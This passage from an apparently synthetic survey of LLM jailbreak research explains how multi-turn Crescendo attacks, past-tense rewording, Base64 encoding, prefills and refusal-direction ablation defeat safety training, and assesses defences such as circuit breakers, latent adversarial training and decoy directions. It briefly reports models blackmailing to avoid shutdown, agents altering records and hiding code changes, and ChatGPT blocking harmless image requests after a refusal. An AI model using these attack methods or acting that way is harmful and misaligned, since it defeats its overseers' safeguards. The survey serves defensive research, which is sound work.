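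This can explain why a defence trained on single exchanges fails. The five conversations all succeeded against a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's activations when they resemble those of harmful text. If the activations behind a harmful answer don't resemble those, the circuit breakers don't trigger. In an earlier study, single-turn attacks on the protected model succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, not far below the 64.2% for the unprotected model. Each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten retries, so part of its advantage over single-turn attacks may come from persistence. The protection also varied by subject, and for one of the ten harmful aims it cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1%.

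The classifiers may have responded to the length of the conversation rather than to harm. Their training data included no long conversations, so any answer deep inside one might look unlike the harmful examples they were trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this. Placing the same harmful answer after an equally long conversation on an unrelated subject would help separate the effect of gradual escalation from the effect of length.

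They also moved the whole history into a single user message, so that the model no longer appeared to have written its earlier answers. The classifier results were nearly identical, and the Crescendo attack generally still worked. The dialogue format mattered a great deal in *ContextualJailbreak*, possibly because the assistant in those conversations had often accepted a premise. Crescendo relies instead on a series of plausible questions and answers, so the model's apparent agreement may hardly matter there.

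Persona drift is probably not the main cause of Crescendo's success either. Crescendo uses factual and practical questions, which kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the Assistant. The model may still be in its default character when it gives a harmful answer at the end, because each step looks like ordinary help. Measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis during a Crescendo conversation would test this.

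### The same request with and without its history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) measured how much a conversation's history contributes to such attacks. They generated 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive views. They sent the last message of each to seven models, with and without the first four exchanges. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

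| Model | Illegal, without history | Illegal, with history | Offensive, without history | Offensive, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

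For illegal activities, nearly all of the attack's success against GPT-4o Mini came from the conversation history. Success against Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near zero with or without that history. The same four exchanges can therefore strongly contaminate one model and have no effect on another, as with the retrieved documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

The results for offensive views are less informative. The last message asked for a first-person explanation of a viewpoint, and the GPT models usually complied even without the history. Their developer may allow such answers. History also made two of the models less likely to comply, and in preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that mentioning a sensitive topic more often led to more refusals. Earlier text about a harmful subject can evidently make a model either more or less likely to comply.

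Every final message in the illegal set gave a professional reason for asking, so even the figures without history reflect one common jailbreak technique. Crescendo would be harder to test this way because its last message may only refer back to an earlier answer and make no sense alone.

### Changes in stated beliefs

Long contexts can change a model's positions even when nobody is seeking anything harmful. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a long task, and asked again. They use "belief" to mean only what a model states or the position its choice of action implies.

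In one set of tasks, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer certain sensitive requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with factual information. The sensitive requests were ones the models had initially disagreed on, so positions on them may have been unusually easy to change. A change could be towards answering a request or towards refusing it.

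Other tasks involved no persuasion. Models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical authors and then answered survey questions about politics. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Overall, their answers moved towards the politics of the text. When the models did their own web research on the same topics, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in the context, they changed 1.7% to 10.8% of their positions.

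Geng and colleagues then hid the sentences most relevant to each question. With the 200 most relevant sentences removed from conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, the same rate as before. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. The evidence is thin for the other model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, or from five changes to two with about 30 cases per condition.

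Such changes build up on some measures but not others. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs moved within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while the choice of actions kept changing as the conversation went on. In Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds formula, each new piece of evidence adds less than the last, which would produce an early shift like the one in stated beliefs. These results show that ordinary text with no instructions in it can change positions that a developer might expect to stay fixed. The reading tests covered only political opinions, so the results do not show that reading a long book makes a model answer harmful requests.

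### When an earlier refusal blocks harmless requests

If context can weaken refusal, it should also be able to cause refusals that safety training was not meant to produce. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) describes a possible case in ChatGPT's web interface, which was then running GPT-5.1. DeVilling began 30 conversations by uploading a watermarked photograph and asking ChatGPT to remove the watermark. ChatGPT refused to do so or to produce a clean recreation of the scene. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated images in each conversation, including a coffee cup and an abstract pattern. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests. In ten conversations without the photograph, it refused none of 40 requests.

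The 120 requests, four in each of 30 conversations, were not independent, because each refusal stayed in the context and could have prompted the next one. But the first request already failed in 29 of the conversations, so the effect of earlier refusals explains little. The control conversations contained no uploaded photograph, so the difference could be due to the picture, the forbidden request or the refusal. A permitted request about an uploaded photograph would have been a better control.

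DeVilling offers two explanations. The earlier exchange may have influenced whatever system judged the later requests, which would be contamination that made the system stricter. Alternatively, the service may have recorded a violation and blocked image generation for the rest of the session, without the text in the context playing a direct part. The four images that got through fit the first explanation slightly better, since a simple block should have stopped them all. But ChatGPT always completed a final request for a short computer program, which suggests a restriction on the image tool more than a general tendency to refuse.

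In 13 of the conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to earlier requests. This is weak evidence, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to the filter that blocked the image. Starting a new conversation restored image generation, but it would have removed both the earlier text and any record of a violation. Separating these two possible causes would require deleting the watermark exchange from the context while keeping the same session open.

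## Why refusal training does not carry over to these inputs

A steering vector, a request in unusual tokens, a prefilled agreement and a long conversation have little in common on the surface. One argument could still explain why each of them can get past refusal training:

1. Pretraining gives a model a broad ability to understand requests and answer them.
2. Refusal training covers a much narrower range of inputs.
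3. Within that range, the model can learn to refuse by relying on features that work well enough there, such as alarming words, ordinary spelling or the usual way an answer begins.
4. Text in the context, or a steering vector, can change those features while leaving most of the ability intact.

Refusal can therefore fail on a request that the model is still able to answer.

The argument supports the conclusion that refusal can fail, but it doesn't establish how often. Few people dispute that the ability to answer harmful requests comes from pretraining. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a base model with no refusal training answered more than two thirds of them. Each of the other premises is an empirical claim that could hold for some models but not others.

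### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes for such failures. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover.

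Their example of competing objectives is a harmful request in plain English that tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking sentence. Instruction training favours writing the sentence. A refusal would then be an odd way to continue, so pretraining favours going on to answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 requests (22%) under this attack and to one (3%) without it. When the required opening was only "Hello!", it gave harmful answers to two (6%), so the content of the opening seems to matter, although these counts are small.

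Their example of mismatched generalisation uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests written that way. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests harmfully. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, but only because it could not follow the encoding, which made 91% of its responses unclear.

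One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would happen if safety training had included many inputs of the same kind. If the problem is mismatched generalisation, the extra examples should largely fix it. If the objectives compete, the conflict should remain even when the input is familiar. Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, it was roughly

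(reward from human preferences) − β · (divergence from the base model) + γ · (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Training of this kind always trades safety against staying close to the original model, and a larger model would face the same trade-off. They also argue that scale can worsen mismatched generalisation, since each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover.

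In practice the two causes overlap. The Base64 attack succeeded only 9% of the time when just the request was encoded and 6% when just the answer was. Encoding the answer as well as the request evidently helps, perhaps because the answer then opens unlike any refusal the model has learned. The cheerful sentence also relies on an unusual opening. Qi and colleagues' recovery training covered prefilled answers with only 256 safety examples and made them far less effective, even though prefills look like a clear case of competing objectives.

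Because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude had not published their training data, Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly. Their results for Claude v1.3 fit it well. That model refused every request in the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, and it also refused a harmless question asked in the same way. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison still worked, so the extra training had not protected the model against other kinds of attack.

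### The past-tense test

Refusal training can fail even on requests that aren't encoded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With a single rewording per request, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 57%.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4, when each request could be reworded up to 20 times.

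| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

With a stricter judge, the past-tense attack had a 65% success rate on GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well on every model, so rewording and having 20 attempts do not fully explain the effect. One possible reason for the difference is that the safety data contained more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events than about the past. Another is that models treat questions about the past as history and therefore as less dangerous.

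A fine-tuning experiment supports the explanation that refusal training fails on these inputs because it doesn't cover them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and past-tense versions of 50 of the requests paired with refusals, then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, so refusal carried over to new subjects once training included the past tense. However, refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack still worked 24% of the time, and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests.

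Summaries of o1-preview's reasoning, however, show that the model often recognized that a past-tense request might be harmful, but treated it as a historical question and answered it. The model may have misjudged how much the past tense reduced the harm, but some of its answers were too general to be of much use to an attacker, so its judgment may have been correct in those cases.

None of these models is newer than 2024, so developers have had time to train against this particular rewording. Other rewordings still worked on some later models, as Golchin and Wetter's did on Gemini 3 Pro, but translation into rarely used languages has almost stopped working on frontier models. Developers can evidently close a gap they know about, but this doesn't show that refusal now extends to untried wordings.

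### Alignment training that transfers widely

Safety training sometimes affects behaviour outside the cases it covers. Refusal training in English, for instance, has some effect in other languages. More strikingly, training on one task can change behaviour on another. Earlier research had found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero. Giving advice is a different task from acting under pressure, so the models had learned something more general than the training examples.

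Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. A model may therefore learn less from examples that closely match a test than from examples that convey the reasons for good behaviour. These results suggest that narrow learning is not inevitable, but they also confirm that a developer can get an excellent test result from training that hardly changes the model's behaviour outside the test.

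How far training generalizes also depends on the training that came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on synthetic documents about the principles it is meant to follow. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on the principles in those documents. The fine-tuning examples fit more than one general rule, and the documents influenced which one the model learned. The same may be true of refusal training, where a set of refused requests fits both "avoid helping people do harm" and "decline requests that sound like these".

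A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports the progress on the blackmail tests but also describes a broader set of simulated deployments in which an agent's failure could plausibly do harm. Agents in these simulations altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

These findings mostly concern how a model behaves when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Resisting jailbreaks is harder. If refusal carries over to 99 out of 100 ways of phrasing a request, the model will almost always refuse an ordinary user, but an attacker only has to find the remaining one. Wide transfer makes attacks harder but does not refute the argument. The claims that refusal training is narrow and that models learn shallow features from it describe the models in these experiments fairly well, but better training methods could make them less true.

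### Whether a jailbroken model is still capable

The last premise may also be wrong, because an attack that gets past refusal may confuse the model and make its answer worthless. Success rates rarely reflect this, since most judges cannot tell whether plausible dangerous instructions would work.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to decline mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. Counting only the questions that the model did answer, they defined

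jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when an attack succeeds, varied widely between attacks and could not be predicted from their success rates. One attack has a second model keep rewriting the text around a question until the target complies. Under this attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost up to 92% of its accuracy on school mathematics, where it had originally answered 94% of questions correctly. It lost very little accuracy to many-shot prompts when they worked, or to a simple instruction cancelling the order to refuse.

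Models trained to refuse mathematics are artificial, so another test used school problems reworded to mention topics such as bombs and drugs. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally refused these problems, but two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time. Across the attacks, accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the same problems reworded with unicorns and magic potions, a baseline chosen to allow for the strange wording.

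Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did no better, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all lost similar amounts of accuracy. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for newer models from Anthropic, where they work. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, with the most reasoning allowed, lost 7.7%.

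Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. The attacks that most reduced Llama's performance used another model's rewriting, while all 28 attacks on Claude used fixed templates. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each attack, as a determined attacker might. Nineteen of their attacks used ciphers, which a model must decode before answering. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and successful decoding was strongly correlated with correct answers (r = 0.79). Much of the stronger models' advantage may therefore be skill with ciphers, but not all of it, since attacks based on role play and planted instructions also reduced performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku.

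Across all the models, the attacks still reduced accuracy on harder tasks, by 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge and by 21.8% on one that needs much more reasoning. Longer attacks reduced accuracy more than shorter ones. In a preliminary test on a task for agents, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Since that version had no refusals to remove, the attack text itself must have caused the loss.

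Steering avoids most of that burden because it adds no text. Removing the refusal direction barely changed scores on standard tests, and Siu and colleagues' steered agents remained competent over many steps. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) provides a toy example of how refusal might be separate from ability. It fine-tuned small models to refuse a simple copying task and found that the last two layers produced most of the refusal, which would let earlier layers compute the answer as before. But the analysis measures only each part's direct effect on the output, which biases it toward late layers. In real chat models, refusal seems to depend heavily on the middle layers.

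The premise that ability survives therefore holds for only some attacks. An attacker needs only one low-effort attack that preserves ability, and several exist. The measurements matter more for interpreting attack success rates, since two attacks that each "succeed" 99% of the time can differ greatly in the harm they make possible.

### One failure or many

If all jailbreaks disable the same mechanism, a developer might be able to protect it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence for a shared mechanism. For each kind of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in activations at the end of the prompt between many harmful requests with the jailbreak text and the same requests without it. They then subtracted this average vector from the model's activations while it responded to other prompts that had previously jailbroken it.

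In four models that are easy to jailbreak, a vector from almost any kind of attack stopped nearly all the other kinds. For example, the vector from gibberish suffixes worked against role play and formatting tricks. The table shows the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each intervention. For the third column, the researchers first removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction, which they computed from matched harmful and harmless requests.

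| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same, without harmfulness component | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

In most of these models, much of the protection depended on the harmfulness component, so lowering that signal is probably a large part of what the attacks share. But the component made almost no difference in MPT, and even in the other models, the vector that remained without it did better than a random one, so the attacks must share something else too. The attacks that lowered the harmfulness signal most also did not succeed most often.

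A general push towards refusal might explain part of this result, since it could stop an attack however the attack works. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves activations back towards those of plainly harmful requests, which models refuse, and adding a refusal direction makes models decline even harmless requests. The intervention also did some general damage, lowering Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

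Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to the seemingly opposite conclusion that different attacks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from a prompt's activations alone, whether the attack would succeed on each of five open models. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods seen in training. When the researchers held out one of the ten most successful methods at a time, average accuracy on the unseen method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing.

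Accuracy may be a poor measure here. The held-out sets usually had 300 prompts each, which suggests that they kept their natural mix of successes and failures. On Llama-3.2-3B, no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The trained probes averaged 55% to 64%. They did transfer badly, but comparing their accuracy with 50% does not measure how badly.

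Both sets of results make sense if attacks work through different mechanisms but have partly the same effect. A gibberish suffix can draw attention heads away from the harmful words, while a new meaning for an innocent word may form too late to trigger refusal. Either could weaken the model's refusal signal. A probe can predict success on familiar attacks by detecting signs of their particular mechanisms, but those signs don't help it predict whether a new attack will succeed. Subtracting a vector can work against all of them because it acts on the effect they share.

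Another of Kirch's experiments supports this reading. The team used the probes to alter activations while the models responded to 100 plainly worded harmful requests that contained no attack. Pushing activations towards what one type of probe associated with successful jailbreaks raised the average compliance rate from 21% to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 5%. The probe was trained on attack prompts, but what it identified also controls refusal of ordinary requests. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes failed to capture.

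The shared effect may not extend to every attack. Ball and colleagues left out encoded requests and multi-turn conversations, and Crescendo may work by making a harmful answer look harmless. Testing their vectors against all 35 of Kirch's methods, and on harmless requests about the same subjects, would show how much of the apparent overlap between attacks is real and how much comes from the vectors making the model refuse everything.

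### The claim that failure is unavoidable

So far the argument concerns what happens with present training methods. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove something stronger, that a prompt can defeat any training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. (This is a different Wolf from the one who studied unusual tokens.)

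They write the probabilities that the model gives to text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. Training might make α tiny, but the proof needs it to be above zero. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so that the odds of the bad component become

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

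An attacker wants text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊, such as text sampled from P₋ itself. The theorem assumes that each added sentence of such text raises log(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average. After n sentences, the average log-odds of the bad component are therefore greater than log α + βn, and they pass zero by about n = log(1/α)/β.

The theorem makes this exact. Suppose a scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and P₋ has an average score of at most γ, which is below zero, whatever the prompt. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

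n = (1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Making the bad behaviour much rarer only slightly increases the prompt length needed, because α appears inside a logarithm. Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, based on experiments on Llama models with two mild behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. With ε = 0.1, the prompt would need about one to seven sentences. At β = 5, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 1.4 sentences.

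Bigelow and colleagues' formula is based on the same kind of reasoning, except that each example in their formula adds less evidence than the last, while here the evidence grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Wolf's team extends the theorem to evidence that weakens as a power law, in which case the prompt would have to be longer.

The paper also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, the experiment fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used text sampled from the copy as the prompt. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences of this text, roughly as the fitted values predicted, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. The paper conjectures that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which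 would shorten the attack.

Conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* omit the theorem's assumptions when they state that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Recovery training works against this requirement by teaching a model to return to safe behavior after a harmful beginning. A model that always recovered might contain no such component, in which case the theorem would not apply to it. Real models recover only some of the time, so whether the theorem applies to them is an open question.

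Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not establish how difficult an attack is. It guarantees that a prompt of a certain length exists, but a shorter one might also work, and even a short prompt may be hard to find. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from P₋, which the experiment approximated by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Someone attacking a closed model would need a good enough substitute or a long search, in which every attempt costs money and may attract attention. The prompt must also fit within the context. Finally, achieving a low average score for single sentences is much less than getting a long, accurate answer to a dangerous question.

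Another theorem covers a system that generates several answers and always returns the one a scoring function rates highest. Choosing from k answers lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only log(k)/β sentences, which is 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers at β = 5. Neither theorem covers a system that can withhold all of its answers.

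## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

The attacks a defence must withstand depend on the attacker's access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its activations or edit its weights, while a customer of a closed service can only send text. Some defences strengthen the model itself, while others add separate safeguards around it, which someone who holds the weights can leave out.

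### Circuit breakers

Refusal training mainly affects what a model writes, so the internal states that produce a harmful answer are still available if an attack gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make those states unusable by having the developer change the model's weights before release. The defence is meant to hold against both text attacks and white-box attacks on activations.

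Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers without the requests that led to them, because a model that sees the request will normally refuse and never reach the harmful state. The other contains text on which the model should stay as it is: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound alarming and, for Llama 3, proper refusals. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. The two losses are

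L_harm = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))) on harmful text

L_keep = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖ on the other text

Minimising L_harm turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until the two are perpendicular, when the cosine is zero and L_harm has no further effect. Minimising L_keep keeps all other activations close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on L_harm and ends with equal weight on both. If a protected model begins a harmful answer, it no longer produces the activations that would normally continue it, so the answer should break off or become incoherent.

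In the original results, the average success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten conditions, one of which was the plain request. The success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefills and from 91.2% to 8.7% for an attack on the model's internal representations. The model's score on a standard conversation test barely changed.

Zou's team reported that a white-box attack, which replaces input tokens with freely chosen vectors, succeeded against circuit breakers 9.6% of the time on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack with a better search and raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. Sampling 20 answers per request raised both to 100%. The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so the defence gave no measurable protection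 against it.

Someone who can only type prompts can't use that attack, but text attacks improved too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts against circuit breakers, and it succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report that people working over several turns broke Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with related methods, on 70.4% of requests.

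Circuit breakers still stop some attacks. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) removed the refusal direction from several models with and without this defence. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 85.1% of the time without circuit breakers and 1.1% with them. But on Qwen3-8B the rate fell only from 90.7% to 77.6%, and on Gemma-2-9B it barely changed. The researchers tried only three to five training settings per model, so other settings might have worked better.

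### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to withstand such changes. The threat model is a white-box attacker who can alter activations within some limit, and the hope is that the resulting resistance will extend to text-based attacks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

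Split the model into a part f, which turns a request x into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an answer. Let y be a refusal, ỹ a harmful answer, and L a loss that is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer. An adversary first looks for the disturbance δ that best produces the harmful answer:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training then adjusts the model's weights θ so that it refuses despite that disturbance:

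minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over θ

The two steps alternate. The adversary changes activations only at the request's tokens, in four layers spread through the model. Further training on ordinary conversations preserves normal behaviour. Gradient descent finds a damaging δ quickly because activations vary continuously. An older method, which searches for a harmful text suffix during training, needed over 700 times as many passes through the model.

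The table gives the original attack success rates on Llama-3-8B in percent. The method in the last column also includes adversarial training on the input vectors, so its results can't be attributed to the latent part alone.

| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training | Extra refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
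| Rewording by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Many-shot prompt with optimised suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Plain refusal training on the new data accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four rows. The adversarial part made the most difference against rewording, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

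Later tests gave conflicting results on how well such models resist white-box attacks. Mishra and colleagues added a steering vector to a Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training and succeeded 91% of the time, although forcing the first word of the answer never worked. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model trained by this general method, they got harmful answers only 6.8% of the time. The two figures are hard to compare because the attacks differed and Mishra's team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas Muhamed's team used three judges of harmful content.

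Another explanation for the low figure is that the defended model refuses most requests that look harmful, even when they are harmless. Muhamed and colleagues gave it 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and it answered only 20.8% of them, while the original Llama answered 94.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found 99.8% compliance with harmless requests, but on a set that GPT-4 wrote for them. A defence can therefore appear to cause almost no refusals on one set of harmless requests and cause a great many on another.

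### Decoys for the refusal direction

Abliteration depends on measuring the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues introduced in September 2026, corrupts that measurement.

A developer or hosting site applies DDO to a model's weights before releasing them. Its threat model is a white-box attacker who knows about the defence and can inspect, run and edit the released model, but does not have the original version and does not train the model further.

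DDO takes over a small number of MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each one reads the refusal signal *a*, the component of the MLP's input along the refusal direction r, and writes

s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

into the residual stream. Here u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r, the numbers s and β set the strength, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. When *a* is strongly negative the neuron writes almost nothing. When *a* is large and positive, as it tends to be for harmful requests, the output grows roughly with a².

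Suppose harmful requests originally differed from harmless ones by 3 units along r, and the decoys add a difference of 30 units along u. The attacker's estimate now points almost entirely along u. Its cosine similarity to r is

3 / √(3² + 30²) ≈ 0.10

Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general bound for attackers who remove several directions. The overlap with refusal is at most the size of the refusal part of the measured difference divided by the strength of the weakest direction removed.

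A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If a request produced the average shift, 3 units along r and 30 along u, ablating the measured direction would remove all of it, including the refusal signal. If the decoy didn't fire at all, ablation would leave 2.97 of the 3 units along r. So for refusal to survive, the decoys must respond differently during the attack than they did on average when the attacker measured them. This could happen because ablation at early layers changes the signal that drives decoys in later ones.

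DDO's training simulates the attack and adjusts the decoy directions to minimise ablation's effect on the model's output. Other terms in the training objective preserve refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. Random perpendicular decoys did little to stop ablation, which still succeeded 72.3% of the time. Training without the simulated attack lowered the rate to 43.2%, and the full method lowered it to 1.8%.

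The table compares defences on Llama-3-8B, with results in percent. The last column shows the best result from an automated tool that tries 200 versions of the weight edit. RepBend is another defence that retrains a model's internal representations.

| Defence | Harmless look-alike requests answered | Attack success, refusal direction removed | Attack success, automated weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
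| None | 94.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.8 | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| DDO | 91.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 |

DDO's main advantage is speed. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, while the trained defences take between 1 and 15 hours. Ablation also succeeded less than 10% of the time on protected models from five other families. RepBend resisted the automated tool much better than DDO did, perhaps because training spreads refusal across many weights and DDO's edits are easier to isolate.

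None of the leading defences withstood attackers who measured the direction again after each removal. Within eight rounds, the highest attack success rates were 58% against RepBend, 65% against a version of DDO with more varied decoys, and 75% against circuit breakers. The attack also impaired the DDO model's conversation, which scored 5.8 out of 10 after the eighth round, compared with 7.9 for the original Llama.

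Adding more decoys doesn't solve this, because they share a limited total strength. If that strength is B and DDO spreads it evenly over k directions, each gets B/√k, so with 16 directions, each is a quarter as strong as a single direction would be. Against the version that concentrates on one direction, attacks succeeded 4% of the time when the attacker removed one direction and 39% when the attacker removed 16.

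Protection against text-based attacks was also uneven. DDO reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes from 27.7% to 1.7%, but the success rate of an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request fell only from 55.1% to 37.5%. This fits the idea that suffixes suppress the refusal signal, while rewording hides that the request is harmful.

### What retraining can still undo

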